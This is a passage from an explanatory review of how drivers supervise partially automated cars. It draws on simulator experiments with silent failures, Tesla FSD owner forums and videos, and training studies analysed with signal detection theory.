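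Besides timing, the two experiments differed in what the car did. The car in Ulm came to a controlled stop, while the one in Manchon's experiment swerved for no obvious reason. The effect also depended on the status lights in the cabin. Among drivers whose lights were always accurate, those with the late failure rated their trust about 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not find this difference among drivers whose lights sometimes gave false alarms or missed events.

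Manchon and colleagues tracked their drivers' eyes and had predicted that an early failure would make people look at the road more. But they report gaze by driving situation and by the colour of the status lights, without comparing the early and late groups. Drivers turned from their phones and tablets to the road when the lights indicated a possible problem. They were responding to a warning, in a car whose Level 4 automation allowed them to do other things the rest of the time.

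### Five drives through a simulated city

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have come closer to testing whether experiencing a system's limits improves supervision. They ran two studies in the same driving simulator in 2024, one from March to May and one from September to November. In each study, participants made five 25-minute drives home from work through a simulated city, with a break of one or two days between drives. None of the participants had used partial automation in a city before.

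The simulated car had a hands-free Level 2 system. Participants had a phone holder and a tablet with a quiz, a radio and videos within reach. Before each drive, the experimenter reminded them that they were responsible for monitoring the car. The attention monitoring followed a UN regulation and a Euro NCAP protocol. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds.

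For the 22 drivers in the spring study, the car handled everything by itself until the last drive. For the 23 drivers in the autumn study, it reached five limits in every drive. Each time, it issued a takeover request with a sound and a message, and the automation switched off four seconds later. Two large left turns and a give-way junction were limits in every drive. The others varied and included starting off from a red light, getting round a postal van in the lane, and heavy rain.

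About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, both groups experienced the same silent failure. A construction barricade stood in the lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not slow for the sign, and it did not brake or change lanes for the barricade. Its display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.8 seconds before impact.

The table compares the two groups. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test on the counts, which is the chance of a difference at least this extreme if the groups were really alike.

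| Outcome | No announced limits (spring) | Five limits per drive (autumn) | Chance if groups were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign | 19 of 22 (86%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 17% |
| Time to collision under 1.5 seconds, among those who intervened after the sign | 8 of 19 (42%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 48% |
| Hit the barricade | 2 of 22 (9%) | 1 of 23 (4%) | 61% |

The drivers who had met announced limits did better on all three measures, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. If three of the autumn drivers had braked just after the sign instead of before it, the gap in the first row would have shrunk from 21 percentage points to 8. Intervening after the sign was not necessarily dangerous, since a driver who braked shortly after passing it was speeding but had plenty of room to stop.

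The reaction times are better evidence because they measure how early or late each driver intervened. Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted significantly faster (p = 0.039). The effect size of 0.67 means that in about two out of three random pairings of drivers from the two groups, the driver who had experienced limits reacted sooner.

The result counts against the worry that drivers learn to rely on warnings when the car announces its limits, at least over five drives. After at least 20 takeover requests, the autumn drivers had good reason to believe that the car would warn them whenever it needed help, and they might have waited for a warning that never came. The Munich researchers had considered this possibility and did not predict which group would do better.

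### Why the faster drivers were faster

The difference in reaction times does not seem to come from how much drivers looked at the road overall. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time while the automation was on, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.66). The attention monitoring may have kept the two groups similar, since it warned drivers before they could look away for very long.

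The drivers who had experienced announced limits did look more at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. The Munich researchers interpret this as better monitoring. In one sense it probably was, because the display showed takeover requests and whether the system was on. But the display gave no sign of trouble as the car approached the barricade. Drivers could have seen the problem only by looking at the road, and the study counted glances at the instrument cluster as time with the eyes off the road.

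The length of individual glances may matter more. The drivers with announced limits seem to have made fewer glances away that lasted more than about 1.5 seconds. Shorter glances could explain faster reactions even if the total time is the same. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Practice could also explain the faster reactions. The autumn drivers had taken back control at least 20 times by the last drive, usually in city traffic and at short notice. They may have noticed the barricade no earlier than the others but got their hands on the wheel more quickly. The takeovers also interrupted the monotony every few minutes, which could have reduced fatigue whether or not the drivers had learned to distrust the car. This group did trust the car less, but the study cannot show that lower trust caused the faster reactions.

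The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited them months apart and did not assign drivers at random. Twenty of the 23 autumn drivers were men, and their average age was 28. Such a sample may not behave like Level 2 drivers in general, and a few unusually alert people could have produced much of the result.

Above all, drivers experienced no silent failure until the last drive, and none of them drove again afterwards. Any system limits they met earlier were announced. The study therefore offers some support for the claim that regular takeover requests prepare drivers for a silent failure, but it cannot show whether a silent failure makes drivers watch more closely on the next trip. The Munich researchers leave that question to future work.

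A direct test would randomly assign some drivers to experience a silent failure early on, record their glances over the following drives, and then expose all the drivers to a different failure. Of these elements, Mishler's experiment had only the early failure, while the Munich studies had the recorded glances and the final failure.

### Warnings for drivers who look away

The three collisions in Munich happened even though the car's attention monitoring met current standards, which allow a warning that can come too late. If a driver looks down at the tablet just as the car passes the speed limit sign, the first warning for a single long glance comes after five seconds. By then, the barricade is 0.8 seconds away, or less than 7 metres at 30 km/h. The car needs about 5 metres to stop, so the driver has roughly a quarter of a second to look up, understand the situation and brake.

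The Munich researchers therefore suggest monitoring that also accounts for repeated shorter glances, including those of around one second, and for changes in a driver's habits. They also recommend that cars announce possible limits too often rather than attempt situations they may not handle. Drivers might find this annoying, but the researchers report that announced limits did not significantly reduce acceptance of the system.

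The researchers acknowledge a problem with this recommendation. As systems improve, they will reach fewer limits and issue fewer takeover requests. If the requests do keep drivers alert, drivers will lose that benefit just as they get used to almost never having to take over. A carmaker could add unnecessary requests to compensate, but drivers might learn to ignore them. The Munich studies did not test whether this happens, since their takeover requests always ended with the system switching off.

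### Failures built into training

Experiments on industrial control have come closer to testing the effect of undisclosed errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. Afterwards, the researchers measured how much of the relevant information people checked before accepting a diagnosis.

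Experiencing failures in training made people less complacent. They checked the automation significantly more, though still incompletely. Unlike most of the driving experiments, this one measured how people monitored the automation as well as how they felt about it. Operators checked a diagnosis by calling up readings on a screen, so the researchers could see exactly which readings they consulted. Driving is a very different task, because a driver can look straight at a barricade and still assume that the car will stop.

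Sauer and colleagues (2016) examined whether the kind of failure matters. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process whose automation was supposed to find and repair faults. The automation worked perfectly for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for a third. A week later, everyone worked with automation that made both kinds of error.

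The training produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were also very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Learning that the system could overlook a fault did not make them suspicious of its diagnosis when it found one. Similarly, a driver who has seen the car overlook a barricade might be ready for the next one but still trust the car to choose the right lane at a junction.

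### A specific hazard or a general caution

After a failure at a barricade, drivers might learn that the car can't handle barricades and watch closely at roadworks, or they might learn that it makes mistakes in general and watch more closely everywhere. Specific knowledge takes little attention to apply but helps only with hazards the driver recognises. General caution also covers hazards the driver has never met, but it requires effort on every trip, including the thousands on which nothing happens.

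The Munich result could reflect either general caution or knowledge of a specific limit. The barricade was a new hazard for everyone, so faster reactions to it suggest that experience with other limits carried over. But one of the announced limits was a postal van in the lane, which the car also had to get around, so the autumn drivers may have learned only that the car had trouble with blocked lanes. A final failure unlike any of the announced limits, such as ignoring a red light, would have been a better test of general caution.

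To learn a specific hazard, drivers also have to understand what went wrong, and most of Manchon's participants did not. When the researchers told them after the drive that the lane markings had been missing, they were surprised that the car needed markings. Drivers who do not know this cannot anticipate the next stretch without markings. They may become nervous about the car in general, or blame something else nearby, such as a bend or another vehicle, and watch for the wrong thing.

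Driving a partially automated car can help people understand it more accurately. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people's trust before they drove two types of Level 2 car on the road, immediately afterwards, and two weeks later. Participants tended to overestimate the cars at first and understood their limitations better after driving them. Unlike most of the evidence on failures, the study used real cars, but it measured reported trust rather than how closely people watched the road. It also did not separate the effect of a failure from that of ordinary driving.

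Such knowledge may also fade. The drivers in Beggiato's study of adaptive cruise control forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered. Drivers might also forget a limitation they encountered once, a year earlier. None of the experiments on failures followed drivers long enough to find out, since the longest lasted less than two weeks.

Interviews suggest that much of what experienced users learn is specific. Nordhoff (2024) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, later renamed FSD (Supervised), to find out why they switched the automation off. They did so when they expected it to fail, when they thought it unsuited to the weather or the road, and when it behaved strangely, for example by steering erratically or running a red light. Some also took over because a passenger was uncomfortable or they were embarrassed by how the car behaved toward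 other road users.

To take over before the system fails, drivers need some idea of where it struggles. On this point, the interviews are consistent with Fridman's finding that Autopilot drivers usually took over before a tricky situation became urgent. The interviews have a similar gap, because people cannot describe errors they missed. Beta users are also likely to be more interested in the system's weaknesses than people who got it with a new car.

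Switching the system off before a difficult junction is also different from supervising it better while it is on. A driver who always takes over at the junction no longer has to supervise the system there, and may relax on the way to it. If the system then fails on the approach, where it has always worked, the driver has no reason from experience to expect the failure.

Software updates make a driver's knowledge of specific weaknesses less reliable. Suppose a driver has learned to take over at roadworks, and an update enables the car to handle them but makes it brake later for stationary lorries. The driver now takes over unnecessarily at roadworks and still trusts the car to brake for lorries. Only general caution would help with the lorries, and none of these experiments shows that one silent failure is enough to produce such caution or how long it would last.

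## What public videos, forum posts and reports show

A driver may go months without seeing the system fail, but public accounts draw on the experience of many drivers. Someone who has never taken FSD over a railway crossing can watch a video of another owner's car failing to stop at one. However, people choose what to post, and their reasons for posting affect what viewers believe about the car.

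### Where failures are on record

Owners' videos attract the most attention. In February 2026, Daniel Milligan posted one on X and wrote that his Tesla had tried to drive him into a lake. He was using FSD version 14.2.2.4, and the post drew more than 1.2 million views, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026).

Journalists and testing firms do their own test drives. Teague's *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* describes a test in which the research firm AMCI Testing drove a Model 3 for over 1,000 miles on city streets, motorways and country roads. FSD was almost flawless in most situations, which made the drivers more confident and caused problems when something did go wrong. Unlike most owners' videos, such a test covers a known distance, but 1,000 miles is too short to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure that never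 occurred in that distance could still happen as often as once every 333 miles.

Some owners log each intervention and the miles they drive, and pool the results online. These logs come closer to giving a failure rate than any other public source, but the volunteers choose their own routes and decide what counts as an intervention.

American owners can also complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In one complaint about a 2026 Model Y, reproduced on CarComplaintData's *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, the owner says the car repeatedly braked for no reason in motorway traffic. The owner lists the software version and says that the car did not have the FSD package and that there was no dashcam footage. Investigators can use such details to look for the same fault in other cars, but the owner's account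 is their only evidence of what happened. NHTSA has also cited press accounts when opening an investigation.

The evidence is stronger when several of these sources agree. In 2025, six FSD drivers told NBC News about problems at railway crossings, and four of them provided videos, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). NBC found seven more videos online. One of the drivers, Italo Frigoli, had braked hard to avoid a collision. On another test with NBC, the software again failed to detect an oncoming train, according to Newser's *Drivers Report Problems With Teslas, Railroad Crossings*. This second failure is stronger evidence than several extra clips would be, because it makes a freak event or a faulty memory much less likely.

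### What owners reported in autumn 2021

Researchers at Michigan Technological University studied what owners wrote on five forums between 11 October and 8 November 2021, when Tesla was opening FSD Beta to many more drivers. From 1,257 posts about FSD, they selected 101 posts and 95 replies that described a problem or responded to one. They left out posts that contained only praise, so the sample cannot show how satisfied owners were overall.

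The researchers excluded 70 posts and replies that did not describe a problem, divided the rest into 273 single-issue statements, and sorted these into 16 categories. Two coders working separately agreed on the category for 254 statements. The table shows the eight most common categories, counting only those 254.

| Problem | Examples | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected lane use | Hugging the centre of the road, going straight on from a turn lane | 71 |
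| Unexpected stopping or slowing | Braking for nothing, stopping half a block before a stop sign | 43 |
| Jerky ride | Sudden braking or acceleration | 22 |
| Timid driving | Hesitating to commit to a turn | 20 |
| Getting in the way of other vehicles | Following too closely, almost hitting another car | 17 |
| Approaching a hazard too fast | Excessive speed at a roundabout | 12 |
| Poor turning | Turning too wide or too tight | 12 |
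| Wrong speed for the conditions | Driving steadily too fast or too slowly | 12 |

Many of these problems were more annoying than dangerous. The researchers suspected that even the most common complaint, about lane use, rarely involved a safety issue. Other posts described more alarming behavior, such as a car that sometimes tried to pull out in front of approaching vehicles.

Only six statements were about the system switching itself off or refusing to continue. Most of the others described the car doing something unexpected while the system was still on, so the forums are a good source on silent failures.

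The most useful posts mention a warning sign that readers can look out for on their own drives. One driver wrote that when a light turned green, the car tried to pass the vehicle in front by using the left-turn lane. Before that, the planned path on the screen kept jumping between following the vehicle and going around it. Another complained that the car hogged the road where there was no centre line. A complaint about "trouble staying in lanes" is less useful because it contains little information about when the problem happens.

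The replies were less helpful for finding solutions. More than half of the 196 posts and replies described what the car had done, and the coders agreed that only 38 resolved a problem. In one of these, an owner suggested turning off Sentry Mode, the car's security-camera feature, to avoid a conflict between FSD and Autopilot. Other people asked which driving profile the poster had selected, or replied that the same manoeuvre had gone differently for them. Readers can also learn from these differing accounts that a failure may depend on the place or the settings.

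Both coders found frustration or anger with the software in 96 posts and replies, and appreciation in 27. The researchers think frustration is a large part of why people post, and they expected some drivers to keep quiet about serious accidents while pursuing legal or insurance claims. If they are right, forums overrepresent irritating problems and underrepresent serious accidents.

To turn the posts into training, the researchers designed cards that each explain one failure, with pictures and an estimate of its likelihood. They had to supply the estimate themselves because likelihood is hard to work out from social media. *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (Mamun and Mueller, 2023) reports that forum material helped people anticipate hazards in laboratory experiments.

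### Learning from friends and strangers

For *Exploring Learning Paths*, Mamun and Mueller (2024) interviewed ten users of Tesla's FSD, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience with the technology and used it for at least five hours a week. All ten said Tesla's instruction on the system had consisted of no more than a brief walkthrough or the release notes for a new version.

Several drivers learned from people they knew. One was uncomfortable handing over control until they had ridden a few times with someone who owned a Model X. Another was one of three people who bought their cars at about the same time and compared experiences.

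Some drivers also ran their own tests. After one driver's car left its lane at a junction and headed for a concrete divider, the driver returned at about two in the morning, when there was no traffic, to try the junction again. Repeating the test can show whether a failure was a one-off, but it involves trying to provoke the failure on a public road.

The users got an overview of the features and common problems from YouTube. It was less helpful for questions about their own cars, so they turned to forums for those. One user followed long-time testers on YouTube and then read the Tesla Motors Club forum for "a counter reaction". Another liked to read several accounts of the same problem to work out what the car could and could not do.

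As they gained experience, the users moved from general introductions to specific cases that other drivers had encountered. This seems a sensible way to build a mental model. But eight of the ten joined the study through word of mouth, and all were regular users, so the sample may leave out buyers who never look anything up. The interviews also cannot show whether the users watched the road more closely afterwards.

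### Who posts, and what Tesla asked of them

The first FSD Beta videos came from a small group that Tesla had chosen. Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* found in September 2021 that they tended to be devoted fans, often with Tesla shares or a role in an owners' club. Most posted referral links that could earn them benefits such as free charging. Some were "professional" YouTube influencers, according to InsideEVs' *First-Time Tesla FSD Beta Tester Provides Outstanding Commentary*.

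Every tester signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. According to Vice, the agreement warned testers that many people wanted Tesla to fail. It also encouraged them to share "responsibly and selectively" and to consider posting fewer videos, and only ones they found interesting. CarAdvice's *Tesla Full Self-Driving testers forced to sign confidentiality agreement* reports that Elon Musk distanced himself from the agreement and said people didn't listen to him anyway.

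This wording does not forbid testers from showing failures, and many did. But Tesla could withdraw the software at any time, and most of the testers who refused to talk to Vice said they were afraid of losing access.

Galileo Russell, a Tesla tester, deleted one of his videos after a clip of a failure in it spread widely on Twitter. He had filmed his car making five attempts at the roads beneath Seattle's monorail, and was pleased with how much version 10 had improved. During the video, the car turned right without warning, towards people on a pedestrian crossing, and he had to brake and take the wheel. Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner who says he drives a Tesla with FSD, posted that moment on Twitter. Russell also told his viewers that he would be more selective in future.

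Some people who post do not depend on Tesla's goodwill. John Bernal, who runs the YouTube channel AI Addict, used to work for the company and helped train its beta software. He told WBUR (2022) about driving with it after he left.

### Whether failure clips mislead

David Zipper, then a visiting fellow at Harvard, shared Russell's clip because he considered such videos some of the best evidence of the risk to other road users. Tesla was publishing no data on FSD Beta's performance at the time. It has since released collision rates, for example in its *Article 39* dashboard, but Senator Markey's office (2026) disputes the company's statistics.

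Russell complained that people take clips out of context. Another tester, who spoke to Vice anonymously, worried that someone might see one bad video, not realise it was months old, and never look at the technology again. But the tester still thought the videos were a great idea because they let future users know what they are getting.

A clip being out of date matters more to a prospective buyer than to a driver supervising the car. A driver who watches for a fault that Tesla has already fixed wastes a little attention at a junction, but if the fault remains, the clip may prevent a crash. Updates can also make the car worse at some things. Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, found that the version that had impressed Russell failed at things the car had previously managed, such as sharing narrow streets with oncoming traffic.

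Zipper argued that nobody should use FSD if it steers towards oncoming traffic or a pedestrian even one per cent of the time. Few people would accept a failure rate that high. Russell's clip shows that this version could turn towards pedestrians, but we can't tell from it whether the car did so on one trip in ten or one in a million.

Clips of successes can lead viewers to overestimate what a system can do. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people use automated machines, told Vice about a friend who sent him a video of a Tesla moving over for a motorcyclist and began to infer all sorts of other abilities from it. Casner objected that a car does not understand motorcycles as a person does, so a car that makes room for one may not make room for the next.

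Tesla has also benefited from showing only what worked. In 2016, it released a video of a car apparently driving itself. *Self-Driving Deception* covers later allegations that the video misled the public, including that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that the car had crashed during filming.

### Why clips cannot give a failure rate

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much posting habits can distort the picture. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 1,000, and drivers post 20% of the failures but only 0.1% of the uneventful trips. Out of a million trips, 1,000 include a failure and 999,000 do not. Drivers therefore post 200 failures and 999 uneventful trips:

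share of posted trips with a failure = 200 ÷ (200 + 999) ≈ 17%

A viewer who took these videos as a fair sample would think the car fails on about one trip in six, 167 times the true rate.

Now suppose that enthusiasts drive the same car and upload 1% of their uneventful trips but only 0.1% of their failures. A million trips then produce 9,990 videos of uneventful drives and one video of a failure. Viewers would conclude that the car fails on about one trip in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate.

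Viewers cannot estimate how often a car fails from the share of videos that show a failure unless they know which trips drivers tend to post. Suppose that 17% of the videos show a failure. If drivers are about 200 times as likely to post a trip with a failure as an uneventful one, the car fails on about one trip in 1,000. If they are equally likely to post either, it fails on about one trip in six. If they are enthusiasts who are only a tenth as likely to post a failure, it fails on about two trips in three.

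Nobody knows how drivers choose which drives to publish. Rafael Santoni, one of the early testers, said he did not publish 90% or more of his testing because it would be too much work, but it is unclear whether he was more likely to publish a drive that went wrong. Publishing habits can also change, as Russell's did after his clip spread.

The number of clips doesn't measure each driver's risk any better than the share does. If the number of customers doubles and nothing else changes, twice as many failures will appear online, but the risk will be the same.

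Public videos can show what kinds of failure exist, but not how often they happen. One genuine video proves that a failure is possible if the system was on and the driver did not cause the problem. The lack of a video is very weak evidence that a failure doesn't happen, especially for rare failures or roads where few owners film.

Clips may also make failures look easier to catch than they are. Russell could post his near miss because he braked in time. A driver who hits someone has good reasons not to upload the footage, so viewers mostly see drivers who reacted quickly enough. Someone who watches many of these clips might learn where the car goes wrong and still become overconfident about their ability to take over at the last second.

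### Videos of drivers who are not watching

Viewers can also pick up habits from the drivers they watch. Vice found that early testers were generally alert and kept their hands near the wheel, and suggested that this was because the software was still so bad. But Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020) noted that some testers' videos from the first week of the beta, in October 2020, showed them with their hands off the wheel. Business Insider reported that Musk had repeatedly taken his hands off the wheel while demonstrating Autopilot.

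By 2026, some owners were posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television while the car drove, according to Lambert's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026). *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, reports that NBC News counted 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Modern Action's *Tesla Owners Increasingly Napping While Driving* (2026) dates NBC's report to 25 August.

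That makes 17 videos in less than eight months, compared with 26 from all earlier years. More drivers may be falling asleep, but more people are also using FSD, and more are looking out for sleeping Tesla drivers.

Some of the drivers may not have been asleep. InsideEVs reported that one person who posted such a clip later insisted that their eyes were open in it. In another case, Teslarati reported that a driver near Temecula, California, was awake by the time the highway patrol caught up. The footage also may not show which system was on, a problem Carscoops raised about a clip of a Model X.

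Electrek's *Tesla drivers are getting caught sleeping on Autopilot* pointed out in 2019 that people fell asleep at the wheel long before Autopilot existed, which is a fair objection to blaming the software for every case. A sleeping driver in an ordinary car soon drifts out of the lane, while another motorist followed the car near Temecula for more than 15 minutes. This is another source of bias in the videos, because even if drivers fell asleep equally often in both kinds of car, bystanders would have far more time to film the ones using automation.

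Besides the videos, NBC found 13 cases in which Californian drivers had been fined, according to the Russian-language report *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). One owner who admitted to sleeping while using FSD explained that the system had improved. In a more recent case, a 22-year-old whose Tesla hit a patrol car told the authorities that he had fallen asleep with the Tesla in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

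Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited NBC's count in a letter to the transportation secretary in September 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had assessed the videos for signs of a systemic problem with Tesla's attention monitoring. He also asked how many crashes involving inattentive or drowsy drivers the agency had identified since the start of 2024, which cannot be determined from a collection of videos, and requested an answer by 30 September. Tesla, the transportation department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

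The letter also cited a message, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", that Tesla reportedly began showing to drivers in 2025. Krishnamoorthi objected that the message encourages drivers to use a system that needs constant supervision just when the car has detected that they may be less able to supervise it.

A video of a driver's nap that ends safely shows that the car drove without supervision on that occasion, and the driver who posts it has usually come to no harm. It is unknown whether viewers copy what they see, because counting videos provides no information about their viewers.

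Joshua Brown's videos of his Model S driving on Autopilot were an early example of an owner publicising a success. In the best known, from April 2016, the car swerved away from a lorry that was moving into its lane. Brown wrote that he had not been looking in that direction. On 7 May, he died near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left in front of his car and the car did not brake (Wikipedia, *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*). Nobody can tell whether the earlier escape had made him watch the road less. The April video showed the car avoiding a lorry that came from the side, but viewers could not tell from it how the car would respond to one crossing the road ahead.

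## Whether learning about failures second-hand changes supervision

Someone who watches a clip of a Tesla turning towards people on a crossing learns that the car can do this, but they may not supervise their own car more closely as a result. In most experiments on the subject, researchers show people videos or descriptions of automated driving, then ask how much they trust the car or whether they would take over. Few researchers have recorded where people look when they drive afterwards.

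### Training with posts from Tesla forums

Mamun and Mueller came closest to testing whether public accounts of failures help drivers. In two laboratory experiments, they trained people with material from forums where owners discuss the shortcomings of FSD, then measured how well people could detect and predict hazardous situations in simulated driving scenes. People who received the training were better at both. Prediction is the more valuable skill because it gives a driver more time to act.

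Mamun and Mueller suggest that forums may provide some of the best training on a system's limits, because the company selling the system has an interest in hiding its weaknesses but does not control the forums.

The training also made people trust and rely on the car less. People who have lost trust in a system may not want to use it, so even if owners' explanations improve safety, they may not improve acceptance as hoped. People may have become more suspicious of everything the car did without learning to recognise failures.

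### Recognising failures or suspecting them everywhere

Suppose people watch a series of driving scenes and say whether the car is about to make an error. A yes counts as a hit if the car is about to make one and as a false alarm if it is driving normally. Someone who says yes to every scene will detect all the errors without having learned anything.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the scenes apart from the inclination to say yes. The usual measure of ability is sensitivity, or d′:

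d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.28 for 10%. A measure of inclination, or bias, uses the same two numbers:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the person leans towards saying yes. The table shows three invented cases.

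| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training, more suspicious | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| After training, better at telling scenes apart | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

In both cases, people detect 80% of the errors after training, up from 60% before. But the more suspicious group has only lowered its threshold for reporting an error and is no better than before at distinguishing errors from normal driving.

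Errors are rare on real roads, so those extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra errors caught. If a car passed through 10,000 junctions and made an error at ten of them, a driver with pre-training scores would catch six errors and intervene needlessly about 1,000 times. The suspicious driver would catch eight and intervene needlessly about 2,500 times.

That could still be worthwhile, because a needless touch of the brake usually loses only a second, while a missed error can kill someone. But drivers may not keep it up. After hundreds of unnecessary interventions, they may conclude that the system was working correctly all along, or stop using it because it is too much work.

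To tell which kind of improvement training has produced, researchers need to know how often people raise the alarm when the car is driving normally. Mamun and Mueller's experiments found a higher detection rate and lower trust and reliance. These results are encouraging, but they could come from either kind of improvement, and they can't be used to determine which.

Any experiment of this sort is also limited because people who come to a laboratory to judge driving scenes are already looking at the road. The scenes test whether they recognise an error, but not whether they would look up to see it in a real car.

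### Dashcam clips before and after a training video

DeGuzman (2023) carried out the signal detection check with real footage in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Sixty-two Canadian drivers took part by video call. Half had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance at least five times, and half had never used either.

Participants watched 16 dashcam clips from YouTube and described what they would do in each situation if both systems were on. Eight clips contained a visible reason to take over, and the systems should have been able to handle the other eight. Everyone then watched one of two training videos, each about eight minutes long. They judged the same clips again straight afterwards, and nearly all did so once more four to nine weeks later.

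One video listed 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 in which the lane keeping might not. The other showed only two failures, each once with a distracted driver and once with an attentive one. In one failure, a slower vehicle cut in while the driver was looking at a phone, and the cars collided. The video then replayed the scene with a driver who was watching the road and braked in time. In the other, the car drifted out of its lane where the markings were missing.

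The list and the video with two failures resemble different kinds of material that people find online, although neither was a clip posted by an owner. A long forum thread is closer to the list, while a viral clip is closer to the video but rarely includes a replay of what would have happened to a less attentive driver.

People who had never used the systems became better at telling the two kinds of dashcam clip apart, and their sensitivity was still higher at the follow-up. People who had used the systems did not improve. Which video people watched made no significant difference to their sensitivity.

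This is better evidence than a higher detection rate alone, because it takes false alarms into account. However, everyone judged the same clips three times, and there was no group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice cannot easily explain all of it, since the experienced users saw the clips just as often and did not improve, but newcomers may have had more to gain from thinking about the same situations again. The difference between newcomers and experienced users was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

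The improvement in DeGuzman's study lasted for about five weeks on average, whereas Beggiato's drivers forgot limitations they had only read about. Beggiato's drivers were using the system regularly, but only two of the newcomers in DeGuzman's study had used one by the follow-up. The other newcomers had not yet had the uneventful trips that could make them doubt what they had learned.

### What would count as better calibration

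After either video, people were also more likely to say they would take over, whether or not the clip called for it. This shift was larger immediately after the list of limitations, but by the follow-up there was no significant difference between the two groups. Newcomers therefore became better at recognising when to take over as well as more inclined to do so, while experienced users only became more inclined to take over.

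The trust ratings were similarly mixed. Better calibration would lower trust only in situations the systems cannot handle, but in DeGuzman's study, trust also fell in situations they could handle. People who watched the list also trusted the systems less than the other group did in clips that required no takeover. That difference was averaged over all three rounds, including the one before training, so the list may not have caused it.

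A well-calibrated driver watches more closely where the system is weak, which takes less effort than being cautious everywhere. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports that road tests of five Level 2 systems by the motoring organisation AAA (2022) had an incident about once every eight miles. Lane keeping accounted for 73% of the incidents. A well-calibrated driver of one of those cars would have paid particular attention to the steering, especially on roads with poor markings.

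Learning where a system is weak can also encourage drivers to relax where they expect it to work. When DeGuzman asked people how the training would affect them, 31% said they would do fewer distracting things while using the systems, but nine people said they would do more. Two of the nine, who had never used the systems and had watched the list of limitations, said they would now feel more comfortable with distractions in situations where the systems should work.

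This is what the rational sampling account predicts, and it would be reasonable if the list covered every failure, but no list does. Public videos have the same problem. Someone who has seen a dozen clips of a car failing at railway crossings, but none of it failing on a straight main road, may decide that it is safe to read a message there.

A long list of limitations can also discourage people from using the systems. Fifteen people who watched the list commented that the systems had too many limitations. Two newcomers said they would not use them at all, partly because they could no longer see the benefit. That may be acceptable for road safety, but it does not improve how drivers supervise the systems.

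### Why experienced users learned less

Second-hand information may help mainly people who have never used the system, so its timing matters. In a separate survey of North American drivers, DeGuzman found that knowing the specific capabilities and limits of adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance affected trust in these systems among people who did not own a car with them, but had no significant effect among owners. Owners seem to base their trust on how the car has behaved for them, with facts from a manual or video adding little.

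That is more of a concern because owning a car with these systems was not associated with a better understanding of them. Both owners and non-owners were more likely to overestimate the systems than to underestimate them. Among owners, trial and error was the only way of learning associated with better knowledge of cruise control's limits.

The survey relied on self-reports and cannot establish causation. Drivers who enjoy testing their car may also be the ones who read about it. Still, its findings fit the dashcam results. Failure videos may help most before someone buys the car or during the first few drives, but many owners probably see them only after months of use.

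### How quickly trust recovers after a failure clip

Even when a clip does change people's trust, the effect may be short-lived. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) tracked trust from one clip to the next. In each of three sessions, 42 American university students watched 30 computer-generated videos, each about 26 seconds long, of a Level 3 car meeting a hazard such as a broken-down lorry, an animal or a red light.

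The first ten videos in each session were meant to raise or lower trust. Half of the students watched the car fail in all ten, and the other half watched it succeed in all ten. The remaining 20 videos contained one, four or six failures, depending on the session.

After ten consecutive failures, average trust was between 1.6 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale. After one more video, it rose to between 3.3 and 3.9. Later in the session, a single failure clip lowered trust sharply, but trust rose again with the next clip in which nothing went wrong. Trust recovered similarly when drivers experienced a mild malfunction in the Ulm simulator.

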